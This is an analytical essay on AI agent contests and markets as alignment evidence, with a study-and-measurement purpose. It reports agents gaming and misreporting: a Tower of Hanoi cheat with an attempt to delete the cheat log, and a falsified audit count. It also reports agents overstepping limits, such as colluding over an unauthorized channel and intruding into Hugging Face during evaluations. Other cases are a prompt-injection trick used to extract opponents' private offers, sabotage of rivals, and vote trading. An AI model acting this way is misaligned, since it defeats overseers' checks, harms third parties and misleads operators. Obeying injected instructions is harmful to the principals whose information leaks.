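# Open Contests and Markets for AI Agents as Evidence About Alignment

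## What a field experiment with AI agents is

A field experiment with AI agents is a study that randomly assigns one change in a contest or market where AI agents already act for real stakes, then compares what the agents do with and without it. People have recently begun to enter AI agents in public contests with cash prizes and let them trade real money. Some of those agents have cheated, colluded or broken agreements, while others kept to the rules. Some researchers treat this conduct as evidence about alignment, meaning how far an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare alignment to a problem economists know from contracts. Nobody can write down in advance what the other party should do in every situation, so a developer can train a system to optimize without knowing what it is optimizing.

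### One agent in one contest

Suppose a graduate student enters a bargaining program in a contest that pays $10,000 to whoever earns the most over several hundred negotiations. The program is an *agent*, a language model that someone has set up to take actions over many steps with tools, memory or money. The student is its *operator*, the person or firm that sets up an agent, instructs it and collects what it earns. She probably rents the model from a developer and builds the *scaffold*, the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, schedule and limits).

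The Concordia Contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, separated the model from the scaffold. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) represents an entry as LLM(f(o)), where o is what the agent observes, f is the scaffold that turns the observation into input for the model, and LLM is the model's response. The 25 teams submitted only f. The organizers ran every entry on the same small model, Gemma 2, so no team could win by using a better model. Where entrants also choose the model, a difference between two agents can come from either part, and scaffolds can differ in many ways. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists memory settings, the choice of tools, the placement of instructions, and the number and roles of agents among the things a researcher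 might adjust until the hoped-for result appears. Operators adjust the same things until their agents win. Preregistration, in which researchers make a dated record of their hypotheses and analysis before they see the data, is meant to stop researchers from doing this.

In a *sandboxed evaluation*, the researcher chooses the model, the task and the other participants, and runs everything in a closed environment. A developer could run the student's bargaining game thousands of times on its own servers, with its own model on both sides. Hadfield and Koh point out that such tests cost little to run, and that researchers can match real-world stakes more easily for agents than for human subjects. One weakness is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behavior. The Concordia Contest fell between a sandboxed evaluation and a field experiment, because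 outsiders wrote the scaffolds but the organizers controlled nearly everything else.

### From tournaments of programs to contests for agents

Contests of this form are older than language models. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Experts sent in strategies, and every strategy played every other. The tournaments became famous for tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Axelrod paid no prize money. The reward for the top entry was attention in his book, as Caspar Oesterheld notes in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*.

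The Santa Fe Institute offered $10,000 for a tournament in March 1990, to be split among entrants in proportion to their programs' trading profits, and said its purpose was to gather scientific data. The tournament grew out of a March 1988 meeting at the institute, and Axelrod was among those who commented on the design. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers call out prices at the same time. Each seller had a private cost for each token, each buyer had a private value, and a trader's profit was the difference between that amount and the sale price. In an example from the institute's manual for entrants, *Double Auction Tournament* (1989), a seller whose first token costs her 100 opens at 410, comes down to 250 as rivals undercut her, and then accepts a bid of 175 for a profit of 75.

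Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) found that prices typically converged to the level at which supply meets demand, and that trades captured nearly all the available gains. In *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994) compared 30 programs from the 1990 and 1991 tournaments. A simple rule of thumb beat the programs that forecast prices statistically.

Entrants at Santa Fe submitted source code, which the organizers ran on their own machines and could rerun against other opponents. The author's code determined every decision a program made. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues, describes a competition in which participants instead wrote and refined prompts for language-model agents. People from more than 40 countries took part, and their agents held over 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't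 tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). A prompt determines a few of an agent's decisions and leaves the rest to a model that the entrant did not build. Such contests interest people who study alignment because the cause of an agent's cheating may lie in the model, whereas cheating by a Santa Fe program would have been evidence about its author.

### Watching, exploiting an accident, randomizing

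People use "experiment" for at least three ways of learning from live agents, and only one lets the researcher decide who gets which condition.

The simplest method is to watch what agents do. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes how agents behaved on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, during the days when it grew from 149 agents to over 27,000. An observer of the student's contest could count how many agents lied about the lowest price they would accept. That count would be useful, but without a comparison group it could not show why they lied.

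A natural experiment uses an outside event that changes conditions for some participants and not for others. *Field Experiments in Economics* (Levitt and List, 2008) describes the researcher as looking for variation in existing data that is "as good as randomly assigned." *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used a disruption of the Moltbook platform in this way. A rule change can serve as a weaker natural experiment. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports immediate shifts in behavior after Moltbook imposed rate limits and content filters, but a before-and-after comparison also picks up the effects of anything else that changed in the same week.

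In a field experiment, the researcher randomly assigns the change being studied. Over 153 days, *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomly gave each visitor to 100 shopping sites the developer's own sales agent, an agent built on a frontier model, or no agent. Both agents used the same scaffold, chat window, greeting and product data, so a difference in sales between them can be attributed to the model. However, the experiment randomized shoppers and measured what they bought, whereas a study of alignment has to randomly assign conditions to the agents and record what the agents do.

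### Where agent contests fall in the standard classification

Economists classify such studies using a scheme that Glenn Harrison and John List published in *Field Experiments* (2004). They judged how close a study comes to the field by six factors: the subjects, the information the subjects bring, the commodity, the task or trading rules, the stakes and the environment. In *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments*, List (2026) compares the scheme's three kinds of field experiment with the laboratory experiment, and distinguishes all four by who takes part, in what setting, and whether they know about the study. The last column below applies the scheme to AI agents.

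| Type | Who takes part | Setting | Do they know? | A version with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | A convenient group, usually students | Artificial | Yes | A researcher's own agents bargain for play money |
| Artefactual field | People from the market of interest | Artificial | Yes | Operators who field agents for profit enter them in an invented game |
| Framed field | People from the market of interest | Natural task and stakes | Yes | Those operators' agents trade real goods in an announced study |
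| Natural field | People from the market of interest | Their everyday activity | No | A marketplace varies a rule at random among agents already trading there |

An ordinary contest fits none of these rows because nobody randomizes anything in it. If the organizer does randomize something, a contest built on an invented game, like the Santa Fe token auction, is an artefactual field experiment, and a contest in which agents sell real goods for real money is a framed field experiment. The contest with real goods becomes a natural field experiment only if it would have run anyway and the participants do not know that anyone is studying them.

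That condition is awkward to apply to AI agents because the operator and the model are separate. When people bid, the person who may know about the study is also the one bidding. With an agent, the operator may know about the study while nothing in the model's input mentions it. The operator may also regard the contest as ordinary business while the model responds to it as a test.

List writes the cost of leaving the field as a sum. The effect that a laboratory study measures differs from the effect in the operating market by four gaps:

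laboratory effect − market effect = population gap + environment gap + awareness gap + participation gap

The population gap comes from studying the wrong participants, and the environment gap comes from artificial tasks and stakes. The awareness gap arises because people who know they are being observed care more about how they look and less about income. The participation gap arises because volunteers differ from people who don't volunteer. An artefactual study removes only the population gap, a framed one also removes the environment gap, and a natural field experiment removes all four. A contest with an invented game can therefore attract the right operators and still give misleading results about the market it imitates, because the other three gaps remain. List's account is about people, and whether language models respond to observation in the same direction needs to be tested.

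### What a study measures, and three ways to get it wrong

Suppose the organizer of the student's contest notifies a randomly chosen half of the agents that they will be disqualified if they make a false statement about their own price limit. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the study aims to measure, for a stated population and comparison. Here it could be the average change in the share of negotiations containing such a statement, among the agents entered in this contest, if all of them received the notice instead of none. In symbols, it is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where Y(1) is an agent's share of such negotiations with the notice and Y(0) is its share without it. Nobody can observe both values for the same agent in the same contest, but random assignment lets the study use each half of the agents to fairly estimate the average missing from the other half.

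*Internal validity* is how accurately the study estimates this number for the agents it studied. List says it depends on four requirements: one participant's assignment does not affect another's outcome, assignment is random, everyone receives the condition assigned to them, and the researcher measures every outcome. If agents that received the notice quote it to opponents that did not, the first requirement is not met.

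*External validity* is the degree to which a result carries over to other participants and settings. Smith and colleagues report that several Concordia entrants' agents scored markedly higher on the public practice scenarios than on the unseen ones in the final evaluation, which suggests that the entrants had fitted their agents to the practice set.

*Construct validity* is how closely a measurement matches the concept it is meant to measure. A researcher who counts false statements about price limits and calls the total "deception" may have counted ordinary bargaining. Better randomization does not fix this problem, because the researcher still has to decide which conduct matters.

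### Permitted play and misaligned conduct

Alignment-relevant behavior is conduct that bears on whether an agent follows its operator's intent and the stated rules, and respects the interests of third parties. Bluffing within a game usually doesn't count, because an agent that bluffs for its operator is playing the game it was entered in. For example, a buyer in the Santa Fe auction who would pay 300 may stop bidding at 130 to make sellers think that is its limit. The Santa Fe Institute manual mentions this tactic in its worked example and calls it "certainly possible."

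An agent's tone is also poor evidence of whether its model is aligned. One entry in the MIT competition, "The Art of the Deal," was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. Another, "Therapist 2.0," was told to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to extract "every drop of value" from the deal. The first was harsh and the second warm, but both did roughly what their operators had told them to do.

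Breaking the stated rules, deceiving one's own operator and harming outsiders are more serious candidates. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, describes a July 2026 case involving at least two of them. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation. They found an unauthorized channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organized efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get information about the evaluation. The evaluation was meant to be sandboxed, and no reading of the task permits the intrusion.

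Most cases are less clear, because the same act can mean different things under different rules. "Inject+Voss," another MIT entry, sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. It asked them to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final, and promised that the sender would not see the answer. Opponents complied, the agent used what they revealed, and it finished among the high performers. MIT Sloan presents this trick, known as prompt injection, as an effective technique. In that contest the agent was carrying out its operator's plan, and the more telling failure was that its opponents gave away their own operators' private information.

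In a contest whose rules forbid prompt injection, the same message is a violation, and the blame depends on where the idea came from. If the operator wrote the trick into the prompt, the operator cheated and the model went along, which is some evidence about the model. If the operator asked only for a good price and the model came up with the trick, the message is much stronger evidence. In a negotiation between two real companies, the message could cost money to a firm that never agreed to play a game.

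The log of the negotiation would look the same in all of these cases. Operators can also intervene after writing the prompt. When programs meet repeatedly with the same color, the Computer Games Championship's *Games Championship Rules* let operators change a program's library of openings between rounds or make its first move themselves. Rivals also affect what an agent does, since an agent that never meets a gullible opponent has little chance to exploit one. Törnberg argues that one population of agents can produce very different outcomes under different institutions, so he proposes running matched populations under alternative rules. Cheating or good behavior could thus come from the model, its operator, its rivals or the rules, among other sources, and its value as evidence about alignment depends on whether it reflects the model rather than the others.

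## How a prize reaches the agent and changes what it does

A contest prize goes to the person who operates the agent. In Colosseum's *Agent Hackathon*, agents build software for the Solana blockchain and must write all the code. Each agent registers itself and receives a claim code, which Colosseum instructs it to give to a human it trusts. The agent cannot submit a project until a human has claimed it. That human links a cryptocurrency wallet, which receives any winnings. Colosseum offered $50,000 for first place, $30,000 for second, $15,000 for third and $5,000 for the "Most Agentic" entry. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, offered $30,000 for a similar agents-only hackathon.

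The prize can therefore change an agent's conduct only through what the operator does and what the agent reads.

### From the operator to the prompt

The graduate student in the $10,000 bargaining contest writes her agent's goal, and small differences in wording matter. An agent told to earn as much as it can has no reason to care how its rivals do, while an agent told to finish first has a reason to hurt them. She also picks the model, and if bluffing helps win the prize, she will probably rent one that bluffs freely over one that refuses to.

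Suppose an entrant then writes ten scaffolds, tests each against practice opponents and enters the one that earns the most. If the top earner lies about its price limit, she enters an agent that lies, even though she never asked for lies and the prompt didn't mention money. The prize can therefore change what a model does even if the model has no goal of winning it and no information about it.

Contests with large and small prizes are hard to compare because operators may search harder for whatever wins when the prize is larger. If agents lie more when the prize is $10,000 than when it is $100, that search may be the reason. The increase in lying would matter to anyone who has to bargain with such agents, but it would be weak evidence about whether a particular model behaves worse when more is at stake.

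### Whether stakes move the model itself

To test whether a model responds to the stakes described to it, a researcher would have to hold constant everything the operator contributes (the model, the scaffold and the goal) and randomly vary only what the agent reads about the stakes. The organizer should also pay as promised, so that the description is true. If agents given different descriptions still behave differently, the model has responded to the stakes as described.

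Even then, the model may have responded to the numbers rather than what they stand for. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing the units of the payoffs, with no consequence for anyone, shifted cooperation by up to 0.636, for Grok. The five models tested often shifted in opposite directions. A researcher who raised a prize from $100 to $10,000 and saw more cheating would need a control that changes the numbers but keeps the stakes the same.

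Several studies have varied only the stated stakes, and a promised reward does not seem to make models work harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as which policy to adopt, to work out how each model ranked them. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who could not see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better. When the researchers added a direct appeal for effort, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time.

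Offers of money did no better. In *Artificial Effort*, a preregistered study of 23 models on eight tasks, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) found that a verbal promise of pay had no detectable effect. Some of the tasks left little room for an effect, since every model could add three small numbers and most could not reliably count the zeros in a large table. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a similar test in which the prompt tied the model's "bonus and continued employment" to success. The share of tasks completed correctly fell by 3.3 percentage points, well within chance (p = 0.62).

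These studies measured how well a model performs, but alignment-relevant behavior is mostly about which action it chooses, and stakes can change that choice. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between a sure number of tokens and an even gamble. They then told the models what the tokens would determine: extra computer chips for an AI system, stronger steering of its future responses toward helpful behavior, or $10 per token for a human. Of the 42 comparisons that passed their quality checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were toward the sure amount. Gemini 3.8 Flash did not respond to the chips or the steering, but when a human stood to gain dollars, it accepted a sure amount 0.67 tokens lower in place of a gamble worth about ten tokens on average. GPT-5.6 did not respond to any of the consequences.

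Zhou and Ackerman also found that the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries beat ones written with no stated outcome only 40.5% of the time. A model's output can evidently depend on what the prize funds, even where the size of the prize has no effect. However, the rewards in all of these studies were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the models took the stakes to be real.

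### Prizes for rank

The operator's incentives depend on how the organizer pays. Caspar Oesterheld, in his analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers it most principled to pay in direct proportion to points, say a dollar each. Organizers seldom do this because it pays people merely for entering, and an entry fee to prevent that might bring the contest under gambling regulations. They usually reward rank instead, which encourages operators to take risks and to harm rivals.

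To see why gambling pays, suppose a contest's only prize is $1,000 for first place. A long-shot strategy has a 10% chance of scoring 100, which wins, and otherwise scores 0. A steady strategy always scores 90 and never comes first.

| Strategy | Expected score | Expected pay at $1 a point | Expected pay with $1,000 for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | $10 | 0.1 × $1,000 = $100 |
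| Steady | 90 | $90 | $0 |

The long shot is nine times worse at the game but much better at winning the prize, so the results mislead anyone who studies the winners. If twenty operators enter independent long shots, the chance that at least one scores 100 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If several did, they would split or contest the prize, which lowers what each can expect. Anyone who reads the winning agent's log will usually find reckless play, and may blame the model even though the prize schedule made the gamble sensible.

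A prize for first place also rewards harming rivals, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent has 50 points, its only serious rival has 52, and the agent can give up 1 point to make the rival lose 10. If each point is worth a dollar, doing so loses the agent a dollar. If instead first place wins $1,000, the agent goes from trailing 50 to 52 to leading 49 to 42, and it wins the prize even though the two agents have 11 fewer points between them. Oesterheld calls such behavior spiteful, though an agent can do it without ill will, just because its operator asked it to finish first.

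He expects the problem to be small in a plain prisoner's dilemma, where players have few ways to hurt each other at little loss to themselves, and larger in complex games. The problem also shrinks as more players enter, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. Two front-runners who can recognize each other are an exception, because each gains whatever the other loses, no matter how many others have entered.

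Splitting a fixed pot in proportion to profit, as the Santa Fe tournament did, weakens this incentive without removing it. If all entrants together have T points, an agent with 50 gets a share of 50/T. If it gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 10, its share becomes 49/(T − 11), which is larger when T is below 550. If everyone has about 50 points, the attack therefore raises the agent's share when there are ten entrants and lowers it when there are twelve.

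Oesterheld's solution splits the entrants at random into Group A and Group B. Agents in A play only against agents in B, and the organizer ranks each group separately. If the rival with 52 points is in the agent's own group, the two never meet, so the agent can't attack. If the rival is in the other group, the agent would lose a point by attacking without improving its rank, so it should keep the point.

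Splitting the entrants into two groups gives less information about each strategy. In a tournament of 40 where everyone plays everyone, each strategy faces 39 others. Oesterheld puts the number after the split at 19, though two equal groups would give each strategy 20 opponents. If opponents are independent draws from the same population, the uncertainty in a strategy's average score grows by a factor of √(39/20), or about 1.4. A contest meant to measure conduct as well as pick a winner also loses variety, since each agent meets about half as many kinds of opponent.

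If the organizer publishes the strategies, an outsider can also undo the design by running the full tournament and posting a single ranking. If that ranking brings prestige, attacks become worthwhile again. Publishing scores allows a cruder version of the same comparison. The organizer could publish only the order of finish, but then readers couldn't tell a near tie from a lopsided win. A close second would earn even less credit, which would make gambling more attractive, and the split does nothing to discourage gambling.

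Oesterheld's argument is about the people who submit strategies, but language models can respond to the same incentive when it appears in their prompts. In the simulations in *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), agents rewarded for outscoring a rival sabotaged the rival's work far more often than agents rewarded for their own results, although two newer models declined to do so. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) reports that some competing agents deliberately marked their opponents down when asked to review each other's proposals. A fair outside judge made competitive behavior less frequent.

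### Paying for the evidence itself

Some prizes reward misconduct directly, because the organizer wants examples of it. From August 5 to September 9, 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, paid people for cases of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards: one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250.

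Each contributor sent in a prompt and a closed computing environment. Palisade ran an agent built on OpenAI's o3 model in each environment, used a language model to search the logs for misalignment, and had people review all the examples. The criteria favored novelty, "viral potential," and misconduct that arose without contrived prompts.

The top award went to an entry based on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between stacks. The contributor told the agent to work out every move by hand, without programming. The agent instead wrote a short program that generated all 255 moves. When the game detected the cheating and recorded it in a file, the agent tried to delete the file. In another winning entry, an agent had to audit some transactions and pass an automated check. The audit failed the check because it flagged too few anomalies. The agent then lowered the threshold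 for a suspicious transaction from $10,000 to $1,000 and manually changed the reported count from 0 to 5.

These cases are good evidence that an agent can do such things but poor evidence of how often agents do them, because contributors earned money only if the agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that people could refine a submission until it met the criteria, and they distinguish this from finding unprompted misbehavior in ordinary use. They also didn't vary the winning prompts to learn which words mattered. If a contributor tries fifty versions of a task and the agent cheats in one, the contributor submits that one and readers never learn about the other forty-nine. The 3% of submissions that won awards (nine of 295) is therefore a result of the judging, not a rate of misalignment.

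In May 2025 two researchers offered the reward to the models instead. They told each model that it could share in a $100 pool if it reported its own misalignment, with larger shares for more important and convincing evidence. They also asked how it would like them to spend its share. Proponents of such offers hope that a future system with hidden goals might prefer a sure payment to a risky escape attempt.

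The researchers asked each model five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported misalignment every time and Gemini 2.0 Flash once, while the other models described themselves as aligned. The reported faults were mild and included making things up and producing biased text. Gemini 2.5 Pro also described its own interest in the bounty as a subtle form of scheming. The researchers accepted the reports and honored the requests by donating to alignment research for one model and running a social bias test for the other.

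It is hard to learn much from either answer. A model that wanted the money would have a reason to invent a confession, as Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out when it declined. A denial could come from a model hiding something serious or from one with nothing to hide. During testing, the researchers had added a notice that they would not pay, and the models seemed to behave much the same. That informal comparison suggests that the question, and perhaps each model's idea of what "misaligned" means, affected their behavior more than the money did.

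In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents the details of a $5 prepaid card, with no task attached, and told them to spend it however they liked. Seven refused, one stalled, and three chose to donate to charity, though one of the three left a human to complete the payment. One agent gave to a digital-rights group when it had access to a profile describing its user as a security researcher, and to Doctors Without Borders when it did not.

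This was a humorous paper with one trial per setup, so the counts mean little. The agents' reasons for refusing are more useful. One agent thought the gift was credit-card fraud. Another found the draft of the paper in its working folder and guessed that it was part of a study. The prompt also asked the agents to "please spend it," so even those that donated may just have been following instructions. These agents had good reasons to doubt the offer, and an organizer who wants to test whether real money changes what a model does has to make the offer credible first.

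### Survival pressure in a simulated market

A contest can also threaten to remove an agent's posts. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where agents earned "karma," a score modeled on Reddit upvotes. In each round, an agent read about a real event, then picked a meme and a community to post it in. Some memes were harmful, meaning they contained slurs, mockery of disability or ethnicity, invented claims about public figures or calls for violence. The prompt warned that offensive memes had a 30% chance of removal and that removal carried a penalty.

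In the ordinary condition, the agent had to grow its balance from 15,000 to 25,000 karma. In the pressure condition, the target was 50,000, and the agent read that it was losing and faced elimination. All ten models picked harmful memes more often under pressure, by 14.83 percentage points on average (95% interval 10.40 to 19.26). GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%.

Harmful memes had half the expected return of harmless ones with the same base value. A meme with base value b earned 6b in the right community, but a harmful meme had a 30% chance of being removed, which lost the agent 4b. Its expected return was therefore 0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b. The agents could not see these formulas, and seem to have assumed that offensive content would earn well.

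The pressure condition changed several things at once, so Sakib and colleagues separated them in a further test with three models and the same 33 events throughout.

| Change to the prompt | Change in harmful picks (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Order to maximize karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Target raised from 25,000 to 50,000 | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
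| Elimination rule added, in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Aggressive wording added to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, and its interval comes close to zero. This kind of comparison can still separate the model's effect from the operator's, because the model, the events and the rest of the setup stayed the same. The label "harmful" calls for some caution, because the researchers sorted 380 of the harmful picks by hand and judged 152 to be genuinely harmful and 228 merely edgy.

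The elimination rule changed what the models chose, but apparently not because their own survival was at stake. Sakib and colleagues checked this by replaying the same events under the same pressure, with the model advising a client instead of investing for itself. If the models had chosen harmful memes to save themselves, the harmful picks should have fallen. They rose in all three models, by 9.1 points on average, and the models also mentioned the risk or harm more often when advising. The models may have treated the rule as a sign of how much risk the job called for, much as they would treat an instruction from an operator who badly wanted to win.

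## What open prize contests have shown

In February 2026 Circle offered $30,000 in prizes to AI agents that strangers had set up, and let the agents choose the winners. Circle's announcement, *OpenClaw USDC Hackathon on Moltbook* (2026), describes the contest as a live experiment in whether agents can judge work and make economic decisions as well as build things. The contest was open to agents running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model send email, use web services and control devices without a person directing each step.

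### Agents as entrants and judges

Agents could post projects on a Moltbook forum from February 3 to 8. The three tracks were commerce between agents, new skills for OpenClaw agents, and smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. A skill is a text file of instructions that an agent can load, and Circle put the contest rules in one. Each agent had to choose one track, vote for five other projects at least a day after the contest opened, and follow a set format for entries and votes. *Altruist and Adversary* (2026), Circle's analysis from the following month, explains that the company partly wanted to see how well agents follow instructions that involve several tasks.

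The forum collected 204 submissions, 1,851 votes and 9,712 comments. Most posts broke the guidelines. Many lacked the required tag in the title, and some agents invented a track that suited their project better than the real ones. Invalid entries received 499 votes, or 27% of the total.

Many agents with top projects formatted their entries correctly but were ineligible because they never voted for five other projects. Some had voted for themselves or voted repeatedly for one project, so they had evidently returned to the forum and could have cast the votes they needed. The vote total doesn't show this problem. If each of the 204 submissions came from a different agent, five votes each would have required 1,020 votes, and the forum recorded far more.

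Circle's hackathon prizes went to a tool for buying model access with USDC, a scanner for malicious skills, and a governance system in which only agents vote. Circle notes in *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) that some of the most discussed projects did not win and that several popular ones were ineligible.

Some agents also advertised other entrants' projects or offered to trade votes. One such offer drew 99 comments. An agent gave up little by trading, because it had to vote for five other projects anyway to qualify. Each vote it got in return brought it closer to winning its track.

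### How much of this reflects the agents

Circle calls the offers alarming, but its rules did not forbid them. An operator who told an agent to win might well have approved of a trade. The rules did not forbid self-votes either, although a self-vote could not count toward the required five.

People may also have written some of the posts. Circle asked several chat models to write a similar offer to trade votes. Some refused, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, while others, including GPT-5.2 Thinking, wrote one with a warning that it might break contest rules. Circle takes this as a hint that a human could have written the original or steered the agent that did. This is weak evidence, because some models did write the offer and Circle doesn't report which models the entrants used. A model that refuses in a chat window might also comply when run as an agent with instructions to win a prize.

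Other signs of human activity were stronger. The most upvoted comment on the original hackathon post was the opening of the *Bee Movie* script, an old internet joke. Other researchers had already found that people could post on Moltbook as agents. Circle acknowledges that if this was common, it could explain the vote trading and the self-votes. Without a way to detect human control, nobody can tell which of these posts came from agents and which came from people.

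The best-supported finding is that entrants failed to follow instructions, since this lost them prizes and neither an agent nor a person posing as one had an obvious reason to fail on purpose. But the fault could lie in any part of the system. For example, votes would be missing if the model ignored the rule, but also if the scaffold woke the agent too rarely. Circle was also inconsistent about the rules, telling agents in its analysis to choose one track but saying in its post about the winners that they could enter several. Circle concludes that agents "rationalize instructions instead of following them," but a post with the wrong tag isn't evidence that an agent rationalized the instructions.

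Someone also offered to trade votes, and the offer attracted interest. Circle does not report how many votes were traded, so nobody can calculate a rate of collusion from the contest, either overall or for a particular model.

Circle's most favorable conclusion is that agents "produce real projects with financial incentives." The projects were real, but the contest can't show what the money contributed, because Circle ran no version without a prize. Circle also had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it paid the prizes in its own currency, USDC, and used the announcement to recommend USDC to people who build agents. The unflattering findings are more credible in this respect because they did nothing to promote the currency. Circle suggests that future organizers tell agents not to collude. An organizer could test the effect of that instruction by giving it to some agents at random.

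### A negotiation contest on a single model

The organizers of the MIT negotiation competition avoided most of these doubts by running the agents themselves. Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* how entrants practiced in February 2025 on the sale of a used lamp, then tried their agents in a preliminary round, an unfamiliar negotiation over a used table. That round had 254 entrants. After seeing their results, 197 people submitted a prompt for the final, which had three exercises, on the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

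Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once in each role, so the final had 197 × 196 = 38,612 negotiations per exercise, and the preliminary round had 254 × 253 = 64,262. The organizers kept transcripts of all 180,098 negotiations.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with little randomness in its output. The organizers began every agent's instructions by telling the model to act as if it had never learned anything about negotiation and to take all its behavior from the advice that followed. They then added the role, the scenario and the entrant's prompt. In pilot tests, this opening made the agents follow the entrants' prompts more closely.

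The organizers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value it created for both sides, the impression it made on its counterpart and the number of messages it needed. They also had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-advocacy). One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the prompts, and agreement with GPT-4.5's ratings was 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

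The organizers used regressions to estimate how an agent's payoff varied with the warmth of its prompt, holding dominance constant. The table converts their estimates into the payoff difference associated with a prompt that scored 50 points higher on warmth.

| Exercise | Average share of negotiations that reached a deal | Difference in payoff, all negotiations | Difference in payoff, deals only |
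|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1 (within chance) |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, though they usually got slightly less from each one. Agents got nothing from a failed negotiation in the price exercises and 500 points in the contract exercises, while each side got roughly 2,700 points on average from a successful rental negotiation.

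Dominance had nearly the opposite effect, but less consistently. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, a prompt that scored 50 points higher on dominance was associated with about $4 more for the chair and 28 more points in the employment contract. The differences for the table and the rental contract could be due to chance. Dominant agents also created slightly less combined value for the two sides in both contract exercises.

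These results give only limited support to the claim that it pays to be nice to a machine. Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in payoffs between individual negotiations. Entrants also chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better ones in other ways. The organizers could have isolated the effect of warmth by adding a warm paragraph to a random half of the prompts. Walsh reports that Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, also cautioned that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will put up with rudeness.

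Many entrants evidently expected toughness to win. On average, the 157 people who entered both rounds made their prompts less warm and more dominant after seeing their preliminary results.

The way the organizers combined the scores also affected which conduct succeeded. Inject+Voss, the agent that tricked opponents into listing their best offers, claimed more value than any other agent, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. The overall ranking counted those ratings, so the trick reduced the agent's lead. It would have come first if the contest had scored only value claimed. The overall winner, which MIT Sloan identifies as NegoMate, had instructions to analyze its position before making an offer and to keep that analysis from opponents. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for counterparts' ratings.

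Because the organizers ran everything, no entrant could step in during a negotiation, switch to a better model, repeat a game that went badly or withhold a log. Each final agent negotiated 392 times per exercise, which averaged out most of the luck. A large difference between two agents' scores therefore almost certainly came from their prompts.

This control limits what the contest can show about alignment. The organizers chose the setup so that the model would do what the entrant wrote. The contest therefore offers little evidence about what GPT-4o-mini would do if the prompt left the choice open, and none about other models.

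The organizers promised to release the prompts and noted that others could use them in new simulations. A researcher could run the same 197 prompts on several current models. Because the prompts would be identical, differences between the runs would come from the models. If one model refused to send the Inject+Voss message and another sent it, that would be direct evidence about the models.

### Cooperation contests and the problem of reputation

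Some organizers set out to study cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* page lists building a community of researchers as the contest's main purpose and gathering evidence about which designs lead to more cooperation as a second goal. Smith and colleagues report that the organizers ranked every agent in unfamiliar scenarios, then had the top five play one another to decide the winner. That last round measures how an agent does among strong finalists, which may differ from how it treats an ordinary population.

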